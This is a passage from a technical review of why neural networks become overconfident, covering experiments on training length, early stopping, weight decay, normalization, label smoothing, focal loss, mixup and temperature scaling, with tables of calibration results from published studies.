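In theory, networks become overconfident because training keeps enlarging their logits after they have fitted their labels. Mukhoti and colleagues looked for this growth in the last layer by measuring the lengths of its weight vectors and of the feature vectors that enter it. They did not measure the logits, which are products of these vectors. For comparison, they trained three more networks with focal loss, a modified cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

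Early in training, the network trained with cross-entropy had smaller last-layer weights than the others. Its weights became larger than theirs between epochs 150 and 250, when its calibration began to worsen. Its features were longer than those of the other networks from the beginning, well before it became miscalibrated, so feature length alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. The timing of the weight growth fits the theory better, but this is still a correlation, since focal loss changes the gradients as well as the final size of the weights.

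A more recent experiment also suggests that the last layer contributes to overconfidence. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, found that a network trained with cross-entropy still gave most of its answers high confidence that didn't match its accuracy. They froze the features and retrained only the last layer for a few epochs, switching off a random selection of its weights in each epoch. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this brought confidence closer to accuracy without reducing accuracy.

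Because the features didn't change, the last layer must have caused at least part of the problem. Ni and colleagues build on the earlier explanation that this layer is trained too much. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because randomly removing weights is a form of regularization and could reduce confidence regardless of what had raised it.

### Stopping before the loss rises

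If longer training causes overconfidence, stopping earlier should prevent it. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with the same ResNet-50 set-up on CIFAR-10. They trained for all 350 epochs, then selected the epochs with the lowest validation ECE, NLL and error.

| Validation measure used to choose the epoch | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
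| Error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| None (full training) | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |

Between epochs 153 and 344, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and ECE by 2.2. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose from about 95.6% to 99.5%, more than twice as much as its accuracy. Network size didn't change, so it can't account for this. Early stopping improved calibration but raised the error rate by about a third or more. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that no stopping point gives both the best accuracy and the best calibration.

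However, the learning rate changed along with the number of epochs. It fell tenfold at epoch 150, and the lowest NLL came three epochs later. In Guo and colleagues' run, the test loss also began to rise after a cut in the learning rate. Neither experiment includes a network trained for equally long at a constant rate, so the effects of the extra epochs and the lower learning rate can't be separated. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs and also saw loss rise while error fell, which supports an effect of training length but doesn't show how large that effect would be under a typical schedule.

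### Calibration and refinement reach their best values at different times

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain the conflict between stopping rules by splitting the loss into two parts. Calibration error is how much the expected loss would fall if the model's final probabilities were adjusted in the best possible way. Refinement error is the loss that remains after that adjustment. It depends on how well the model's output separates the classes, so it is closely related to discrimination.

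In the two-class example from the theory section, with a margin of 5, the test loss of 0.507 is the sum of a refinement error of 0.325 and a calibration error of 0.182. If the margin grew further, only the calibration error would increase, while learning to classify more inputs correctly would reduce the refinement error.

Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first, then the total loss, then refinement error. They turned off weight decay to make the effect more visible, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

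In their account, as training separates the classes in the training set, the network has to become very confident to stay calibrated on the training data, where it is almost always right. Its accuracy on new data is lower, but its confidence there is nearly as high, so overconfidence is largely the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. At the end of training, the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues had an ECE of 4.35% and an error rate of 4.95%, which fits this account well. If it classified nearly all of its training images correctly, overconfidence was almost as large as the accuracy gap.

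On this account, a larger network may fit the training labels more completely, which raises its confidence, but it may also make fewer test errors, which limits how overconfident it can be. Whether ECE rises or falls with size would then depend on which effect is stronger. The smallest networks have the most room to improve their fit, and a network that already fits every label can become only a little more confident.

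Since temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error after training, Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch by refinement error alone. To do this, they fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They trained a ResNet-18 and a wider residual network ten times on each of three datasets, this time with weight decay, and applied temperature scaling to every selected network. These are the averages for the ResNet-18 on two of the datasets.

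| Dataset | Validation measure used to choose the epoch | Test accuracy | Test NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 94.6% | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10 | Error | 95.1% | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL after scaling | 95.1% | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 73.2% | 1.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | Error | 73.1% | 1.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL after scaling | 73.0% | 0.983 |

On CIFAR-10, stopping at the lowest NLL lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, as the earlier experiments would suggest. On CIFAR-100 it didn't lower accuracy, unlike in Guo and colleagues' run, where test error fell by 2 percentage points while the loss was rising. The new rule still gave a loss about 3% lower on CIFAR-100, because the probabilities separated the classes better even though the network got no more answers right. On SVHN, the rules gave nearly the same results. Training beyond the lowest loss therefore has a modest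 benefit, which accuracy alone doesn't always show.

The same order of events appeared outside image classification. Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network and a decision-tree method on tables of data from many fields. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, NLL reached its best value earliest on average, NLL after scaling reached it later, and accuracy peaked late. The decision trees showed the same pattern, so it can't be peculiar to deep networks. On small datasets, the results were too noisy to show which stopping rule was better. This matters for fine-tuning, where a developer may have only a few hundred validation examples for choosing the stopping epoch.

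### When longer training doesn't lead to overconfidence

Calibration doesn't have to reach its best value first. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression on two classes of Gaussian data. They varied the strength of a penalty on the weights in place of training time, since a weaker penalty allows larger weights, as longer training does.

The model is calibrated when the length of its weight vector, adjusted for the spread of the data, equals a number that measures how well the vector's direction separates the classes. That number is 2.56 for an error rate of 10% and 3.29 for an error rate of 5%. A model that halves its error rate from 10% to 5% by improving the direction can therefore lengthen its weights by 28% and stay calibrated. It becomes overconfident only if the weights grow more than that.

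Whether calibration or refinement peaks first depends on the data. When most input features were about equally informative, calibration was best at a stronger penalty than refinement, so the model that separated the classes best was already overconfident. Berta and colleagues note that this matches what they see in image classification. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, the order was reversed, and the model that separated the classes best was still underconfident. Longer training therefore does not always produce overconfidence, even in logistic regression.

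The recent deep-network experiments use residual networks, a mid-2010s design, on small images. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, still describe the causes of overconfidence as "hypothesised or empirically observed". Berta and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could help in fine-tuning large pretrained models, where training well past the lowest loss is sometimes beneficial, but they didn't test it there.

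## Controlled experiments on weight decay and normalization

Weak weight decay and normalization are the other two suspected causes of overconfidence, and they became common around the same time. Guo and colleagues note that the best ImageNet models of 2015 used an order of magnitude less weight decay than earlier ones, partly because Batch Normalization seemed to make strong decay unnecessary. Comparing old networks with new ones can't separate the two causes, so Guo and colleagues tested each on its own.

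### Stronger decay than accuracy requires

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet at many strengths of weight decay, with Batch Normalization and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) as the only other regularization. The error rate was lowest at an intermediate strength. ECE kept falling well past that point and rose slightly only at the strongest settings, where the decay may have been hampering training. A developer who tunes decay for accuracy would therefore choose a setting with a higher ECE than somewhat stronger decay would give. Clarté and colleagues found a similar conflict between accuracy and calibration in their idealised two-layer network.

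A lower ECE is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall. A network whose weights had all shrunk to zero would give every class the same probability, so its predictions would be nearly calibrated but useless.

Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, suspected that the usual decay rate for ResNets, 0.0001, was too small to regularize anything, so they tried larger ones. Up to 0.001, stronger decay improved both test loss and ECE. Beyond that, calibration and accuracy moved in opposite directions. At 0.003 and above, all the weights collapsed to zero, which took about 50 epochs at 0.003.

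Joo and Chung also tested whether any rate of weight decay would shrink the logits to the right size. To set a target, they took the network trained at the usual rate, found the temperature that minimised its test loss, and measured the length of the rescaled logit vectors. No rate reached this target. At 0.001 and below, the logits were still much too large, and at 0.003 and above the network collapsed. Weight decay therefore shrank the logits but could not calibrate the network by itself.

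Penalising the logits directly worked better than weight decay. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a penalty on their squared length reduced the average length from 43.8 to 10.6 and ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%, while accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%. This supports the idea that large logits cause much of the overconfidence and suggests that weight decay controls them indirectly.

The choice of weight decay can also affect predicted probabilities more than predicted classes in networks that don't classify images. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tuned weight decay on image, graph, tabular and text classification, and compared tuning it for a single model with tuning it for the averaged predictions of several models. The choice between these two approaches had mixed effects, mainly on calibration.

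### With and without Batch Normalization

Guo and colleagues trained a 6-layer convolutional network with and without Batch Normalization. The normalized network was slightly more accurate but had a higher ECE, whatever hyperparameters they used for it, including low and high learning rates. They offer no explanation and write that it is difficult to pinpoint how Batch Normalization affects a model's final predictions.

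Batch Normalization may increase overconfidence by speeding up training. It makes networks easier to train, so in the same number of epochs the normalized network may fit its labels more closely and continue further into the phase in which only larger logits can lower the loss. If so, normalization would cause overconfidence only in the way that extra epochs do. Comparing networks with and without normalization at the same training loss would test this, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

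Other experiments show that normalization doesn't always harm calibration. *Improving Model Accuracy for Imbalanced Image Classification Tasks* (2020) found that adding a final Batch Normalization layer to a convolutional network gave a much lower ECE. The image classes were very unequal in size, which limits the comparison with Guo and colleagues. The position of the layer may also matter. A normalization layer near the output can restrict the size of the signals that determine the logits, whereas the last layer can still enlarge the logits if normalization comes earlier in the network.

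In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) changed the normalization in trained networks without changing the weights. Batch Normalization normally stores the mean and spread of its signals during training and reuses them on new data. They instead recomputed both from each batch of test images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set built to resemble the original, this lowered ECE from 8.5% to 6.5% and accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. If the network was overconfident throughout, it must have become considerably less confident. Since the weights were the same, the whole change came from the normalization statistics.

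Batch Normalization divides each signal by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the signal's variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A larger ε shrinks the signals, much as a temperature shrinks the logits. In another of their tests, raising ε after training noticeably improved ECE on ordinary test images, but accuracy collapsed once ε exceeded about 100 times its default.

Nado and colleagues also swapped the type of normalization in one network and retuned all the hyperparameters each time. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, instance normalization, which computes its statistics from each image and channel separately, gave much better calibration but lower accuracy. The retuning makes this comparison cleaner than most, but it concerns out-of-domain data. Together, these results make it hard to blame normalization in general for overconfidence, because its effect depends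 on the type, the position and the statistics it uses.

### Why normalization changes what decay does

The two factors also interact. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that decay cannot restrict a layer's function if normalization follows the layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs *x* by weights **w**, and Batch Normalization then subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

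$$\frac{x\mathbf{w} - \mu(x\mathbf{w})}{\sigma(x\mathbf{w})}$$

If all the weights double, *x***w**, μ and σ double too, and the ratio stays the same. Because of this property, called scale invariance, decay can make these weights arbitrarily small without changing any prediction.

The size of the weights still affects how fast they change. With weights twice as long, the gradient is half as large, and each step changes their direction by only a quarter as much, because the smaller step also acts on a longer vector. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective learning rate is

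$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2}$$

For Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is η/‖**w**‖. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to **w** and each gradient step increases ‖**w**‖. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing and the layer learns more and more slowly. Decay stops this growth and so keeps the effective learning rate up.

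Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. Test error was about the same for all combinations of learning rate and weight decay that gave the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the strength of weight decay hardly mattered unless it was very large.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea layer by layer on CIFAR-100 in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet from 73.6% to 77.7%. Almost all the gain came from decay on the normalized convolutional layers, where it doesn't restrict the functions the network can represent. Decay on the last layer, the only one without normalization, made little difference to accuracy.

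They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled its weights to match the weight lengths at that epoch in a network with decay. The rescaling didn't change the predictions, but it gave the network the same effective learning rate as the one with decay and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a related proof that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace decay in scale-invariant networks.

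None of this applies to the last layer. Its outputs are the logits, so doubling its weights doubles the logits, apart from any bias terms, and weight decay on this layer directly limits confidence. In residual networks, some of the normalization layers' scale parameters have a similar effect. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that decay on these parameters can regularize the network if some path from them to the output avoids further normalization.

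Other experiments also suggest that much of the overconfidence lies in the last layers. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, froze its convolutional layers and trained a new three-layer classifier on the same images. ECE fell from 21.7% to 7.1%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 71%. Training loss also fell, from 0.116 to 0.089, so a lower training loss doesn't always mean worse calibration, and they argue that the method doesn't simply reduce overfitting. The new classifier had a different structure, and they report the best of several sizes, so some of the improvement may come from that choice. *Go Small and Similar* (2021), which penalised a 110-layer ResNet for large outputs, found that the penalty mainly changed the weights of the last layer.

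These results may explain why accuracy and calibration were best at different decay strengths in Guo and colleagues' sweep. Decay on the normalized layers would have affected accuracy through the learning rate, while decay on the last layer would have reduced the logits, so the best strength for one needn't be the best for the other. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues applied a single strength in each run and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not ECE. Repeating the layer-by-layer experiment and measuring ECE would test it. The effective learning rate could also influence calibration, since test loss began to rise soon after learning-rate cuts in the experiments on training length.

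### Layer normalization in transformers

Van Laarhoven's scale-invariance argument covers the layer normalization used in transformers if a layer's whole weight matrix is scaled by the same factor. But each transformer block adds its output to its input, and normalization usually acts on the sum. Doubling one block's output weights then changes their proportions in the sum, which changes the predictions. Scale invariance therefore holds at best approximately for a single weight matrix in a transformer, and weight decay may restrict the function that matrix computes to some extent.

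Language-model pretraining gives some support to the view that weight decay mainly helps optimisation. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) found that decay lowered the training loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. If decay worked mainly by limiting what the model could fit, it should have raised the training loss. Also applying decay to the layer normalization parameters made no difference at a strength of 0.1 but gave worse results at 0.3.

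These experiments did not measure calibration, and none of the controlled comparisons above tested how a transformer's confidence changes with and without layer normalization. Guo and colleagues' result is for Batch Normalization in a small image network, and extending it to fine-tuned transformers is a guess. Layer normalization could even reduce overconfidence, since applying it just before the classifier keeps the features at a standard scale, which leaves fewer ways for the logits to grow.

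### How much decay does during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually relies on AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Each step multiplies every decayed weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, and then adds Adam's update. The total shrinkage due to decay alone is easy to calculate. With a learning rate of 0.00002 (2 × 10⁻⁵), a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it is

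$$(1 - 0.00002 \times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.002} \approx 0.998$$

Decay shrinks the weights by about 0.2%. The same formula gives very different results for other kinds of training, assuming a constant learning rate.

| Training run | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Shrinkage from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network from scratch, plain gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 63% |
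| Fine-tuning with AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Short fine-tuning run with AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.01% |
| Adapter training with AdamW | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2% for each adapter matrix |

The settings are illustrative, but the first two rows differ so much that the details hardly matter. Decaying the learning rate linearly to zero, as is common in fine-tuning, would halve the 0.2%.

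The effect on confidence is negligible. Shrinking the last layer's weights by 0.2% would reduce a two-class margin of 5 to 4.99 and confidence from 99.33% to 99.32%. Even if the shrinkage multiplied through 12 layers with no normalization to cancel it, the margin would be 4.88 and the confidence 99.2%. Decay also has little effect through the effective learning rate, because weights that are 0.2% shorter raise it by only 0.2% with Adam.

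Adam's updates are also much larger than those from weight decay. When the gradients for a weight keep the same sign, each Adam step moves it by roughly the learning rate. With λ = 0.01, decay moves a weight of 0.1 by only a thousandth of that. The two would balance only if the weight reached 1/λ = 100, and transformer weights are usually well below 1.

In the two-class example with a penalty, training stopped because the gradient shrank until the penalty matched it. Adam largely removes this limit by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps need not shrink as the loss approaches zero. A fine-tuned model's logits can therefore keep growing despite the usual weight decay. In practice, the small learning rate and small number of steps are more likely to limit this growth.

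These are calculations, not experimental results. In the closest test, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models of many sizes with several weight decay rates and found no clear trends in out-of-domain ECE. That fits the calculations, although the models were trained with a different optimiser, and differences between architectures could hide a modest effect of decay.

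Weight decay may matter more during pretraining than during fine-tuning, because pretraining takes far more steps and often uses stronger decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a language model with about a billion parameters, combining decay strengths of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 with three learning rates. It then fine-tuned each version on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger decay in pretraining led to better performance after fine-tuning. The model that performed best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. The experiment didn't measure calibration, so it is unknown whether stronger decay in pretraining also reduces overconfidence.

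### Decay towards zero and decay towards the pretrained weights

A developer could make weight decay matter in fine-tuning by raising it. Shrinking the weights by 10% over 10,000 steps at the same learning rate would take a decay of about 0.5, which is 50 times the usual value. But this would shrink all the decayed weights, including those that fine-tuning had no reason to change. Any shrinkage that normalization didn't cancel would gradually erase what the model had learned in pretraining.

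An alternative is to penalise the distance from the pretrained weights **w**₀ instead of the distance from zero:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_0 \rVert^2$$

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, ordinary weight decay pulls it towards zero with a force proportional to 0.52. Decay towards the pretrained weights pulls it back towards 0.50 with a force proportional to 0.02. This penalty doesn't pull on weights that haven't moved, so it can be strong without damaging the pretrained model.

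A penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values should make it harder for the model to fit every label by changing its features. But a new last layer has no pretrained weights to return to. If the developer leaves it unpenalised, it can still scale up the logits once the training examples are separable, and the model may become overconfident. For calibration, the last layer probably needs its own penalty towards zero. This follows from the arguments above, but the experiments described here don't test it.

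With a low-rank adapter, ordinary decay already has this effect. The adapted weight matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Weight decay acts only on the trained matrices *B* and *A*, not on the frozen *W*₀. As *B* and *A* shrink, their product shrinks at twice the relative rate, and *W* moves back towards its pretrained value *W*₀ rather than towards zero. Bayesian methods also interpret this decay as a Gaussian prior on the adapter's weights. With the adapter settings in the table, decay alone would shrink the product by only about 4% over 10,000 steps.

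The effect of stronger adapter decay on confidence should depend on how the model produces its logits. If it scores the classes with the pretrained output layer, for instance by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", heavy decay moves its predictions back toward the pretrained model's probabilities, which may not be well calibrated for the task. If a new classification layer produces the logits, decay on the adapter alone does not stop that layer's weights from growing.

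## Controlled experiments that change the loss or the labels

A one-hot label gives the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Cross-entropy on such labels can always fall further if the logits grow. If this causes overconfidence, changing the labels or the loss should reduce it, even when the network, the data and the training schedule stay the same. Researchers have tested this prediction with label smoothing, a confidence penalty, focal loss and mixup.

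### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a small part of the target probability away from the labelled class and spreads it over all the classes. With *K* classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for class *k* is

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the labelled class a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Some versions divide α among only the wrong classes, so the labelled class's target is 0.9.

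The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so with smoothed labels it reaches zero at finite logits. With ten classes, this happens when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.51. If the gap grows larger, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the gap, so training no longer favours confidence above 91% on any training example.

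A cap on training confidence doesn't guarantee calibration on new data. The earlier two-class model gives every input the same margin and is right on all training examples and 90% of test examples. Label smoothing with α = 0.2 stops training at 90% confidence, which is calibrated. With α = 0.1 the model is overconfident at 95%, and with α = 0.4 it is underconfident at 80%. As with a penalty on the weights, the right strength depends on the test accuracy.

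Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured how label smoothing affects calibration on three tasks. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet from 15.0% to 2.4%. With α = 0.1, ECE fell from 7.1% to 3.5% for an ImageNet classifier and from 5.6% to 1.9% for the next-word predictions of an English-to-German translation model. Temperature scaling of the models trained on hard labels gave slightly lower ECEs of 2.1%, 2.2% and 1.8%, respectively.

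The translation model trained on smoothed labels produced better translations than the hard-label model, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was worse at every temperature tested, so its probabilities predicted the next word less well overall.

### A penalty on confident predictions

Gabriel Pereyra and colleagues proposed in 2017 to penalise confidence directly, by subtracting the entropy *H* of the predicted probabilities from the loss:

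$$L = -\ln p_c - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p*_c is the probability of the labelled class and β sets the strength of the penalty. Confident predictions have low entropy, so the penalty is larger for them.

Label smoothing is closely related to the entropy penalty. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang wrote the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the distance between the predictions and equal probabilities for all classes. The two penalties differ most when the model is nearly certain. As a wrong class's probability approaches zero, the smoothing penalty grows without limit, while that class's term in the entropy penalty shrinks to zero.

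This makes the confidence penalty much weaker at common settings. In the two-class example, training stops where the margin *s* times the confidence equals 1/β. With β = 0.1, a standard choice, *s* is about 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. Stopping at 90% confidence would require β ≈ 0.5. A model that can fit all its labels may therefore remain very overconfident despite the penalty.

### Focal loss

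Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the labelled class rises:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_c)^{\gamma} \ln p_c$$

Focal loss with γ = 0 is cross-entropy. With γ = 3, an example whose labelled class has a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.0001, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy, and one at 10% has a loss of 1.68, compared with 2.30. Nearly all of the training signal then comes from examples that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

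Mukhoti and colleagues proved that, for one-hot labels, focal loss is never smaller than the NLL minus γ times the entropy:

$$L_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; -\ln p_c - \gamma H(p)$$

They therefore interpret focal loss as NLL with a built-in confidence penalty. This interpretation is loose, because the two losses have different minima. In the two-class example with γ = 3, NLL with the penalty is lowest at a confidence of 63%, while focal loss keeps falling until confidence reaches 100%.

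Focal loss works as a brake instead of a cap. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that it multiplies the last layer's cross-entropy gradient by

$$g(p_c,\gamma) = (1-p_c)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p_c\,(1-p_c)^{\gamma-1}\ln p_c$$

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 when the labelled class has a probability of 20%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. A training example therefore almost stops enlarging the logits once the network is fairly confident in its label.

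Focal loss and label smoothing can also reduce confidence too much. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that neither is a proper scoring rule. For an event with a true probability of 90%, the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 65% under focal loss with γ = 3, and at 86% under two-class label smoothing with α = 0.1. A network that cannot memorise its labels, because the data are plentiful or the labels noisy, should therefore become underconfident when trained with a strong focal loss.

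Mukhoti and colleagues compared cross-entropy, label smoothing (α = 0.05) and focal loss on 11 combinations of dataset and network. For focal loss, they set γ to 5 on examples where the network gave the labelled class a probability below 20%, and to 3 on the rest. Each cell of the table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
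|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% → 1.4% | 3.0% → 1.7% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% → 3.4% | 7.8% → 4.0% | 4.5% → 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.1% → 4.4% | 11.0% → 5.9% | 8.6% → 4.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% → 5.5% | 15.2% → 6.5% | 1.8% → 1.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.9% → 2.4% | 4.8% → 2.5% | 6.9% → 2.2% |
| Movie-review sentiment, Tree-LSTM | 7.4% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 4.1% | 9.2% → 1.8% |

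Focal loss lowered the unscaled ECE in 10 of the 11 cases, and the error rate usually changed by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it also gave lower test error and lower ECE than cross-entropy under every stopping rule tested, so its advantage differs from that of stopping earlier.

The exceptions occurred when the strength of the label smoothing or focal loss didn't suit the task. On Tiny-ImageNet, cross-entropy and label smoothing gave almost the same ECE, but the cross-entropy network was overconfident (best temperature 1.4) and the smoothed one was underconfident (0.7). On the sentiment task, focal loss raised ECE. With γ fixed at 3, ECE rose to 16.1% and the best temperature was 0.5, a sign of the underconfidence that an improper loss can produce.

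### Mixup

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and mixes both the inputs and the labels in that proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph with λ = 0.7 has a target of 70% cat and 30% dog. The value of λ is drawn at random, and its spread depends on a setting that *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) fixes at 0.3 in its comparison of calibration methods. At 0.3, most draws lie near 0 or 1, and the larger target averages about 87% when the two examples belong to different classes.

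According to *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), mixup was originally meant to improve generalisation, not calibration. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues, who found that networks trained with mixup were significantly better calibrated than conventionally trained networks. Mixup is a less clean test of what causes overconfidence than label smoothing because it changes the inputs as well as the labels. The mixed label is also only a guess at how uncertain the blended image should be.

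### The comparison after rescaling

A developer who can rescale a model after training doesn't need low ECE beforehand, so Wang and colleagues asked which loss gives the best probabilities after temperature scaling. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times each.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
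| SVHN | 3.0% → 0.7% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% → 3.1% | 5.9% → 5.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Before scaling, cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset. After scaling it had the lowest, although on CIFAR-100 its ECE was only 0.02 points below that of label smoothing. A penalty on the absolute size of the logits also gave a higher ECE than cross-entropy after scaling on the three image datasets, but a lower one on 20 Newsgroups.

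To explain this, Wang and colleagues recorded, for each training image, the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Images learned late are presumably harder. In the networks trained with cross-entropy, the largest logit varied widely across images and tended to be larger for those learned early. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed the logits of easy and hard images into the same narrow range. Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't restore the difference between easy and hard images that training has removed.

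They then tried the opposite of focal loss, with a weight of (1 + *p*_c)^γ that favours examples the network is already confident about. As expected, this made overconfidence worse in most cases, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy remained good on SVHN, and a mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups.

Wang and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours cross-entropy, because they chose the strength of each regularizer by its ECE on the test data before scaling, and the best strength before scaling may not be the best afterwards. This choice also led them to strong focal losses that reduced accuracy. With γ = 5, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. Mukhoti and colleagues reached the opposite result with focal-loss networks that kept their accuracy. After scaling, these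 networks had a lower ECE than cross-entropy networks in all 11 comparisons, though some of the margins were very small.

After scaling, models trained with label smoothing had a higher ECE than models trained with cross-entropy in all 11 of Mukhoti and colleagues' comparisons and all four of Wang and colleagues'. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends training image models without label smoothing and rescaling them afterwards.

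Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight image tasks and tested them on both in-domain data and data from other sources, such as different hospital scanners. They fixed the strength of each regularizer in advance for all tasks. Once they rescaled the models' outputs, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and they conclude that anyone who can rescale doesn't need a special training loss.

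Without rescaling, training with label smoothing and a confidence penalty together gave the lowest out-of-domain ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, it was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method achieved this consistently on its own. In networks fine-tuned from large pretrained image models, the combination was best out-of-domain on six tasks, but often worsened in-domain calibration. A model that is less confident on everything would produce the same pattern, because its lower confidence would fit the reduced accuracy out-of-domain but be too low in-domain.

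Other changes to training can still help after temperature scaling. Horowitz and Gal add a penalty when the network gives different probabilities to examples that it represents as similar. They compared it with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and four other methods, choosing all hyperparameters by validation NLL. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest NLL in seven of eight image and tabular settings, though not on text. They also show that averaging the predictions of similar examples cannot remove overconfidence that those examples share, so the gain must come from something other than a general reduction in confidence.

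### What label smoothing does to a teacher's probabilities

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from a teacher network's probabilities instead of one-hot labels. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes carry useful information, such as how much a particular photograph of a cat looks like a dog.

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing can damage the information a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout (randomly switching off units) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student had a higher error of 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

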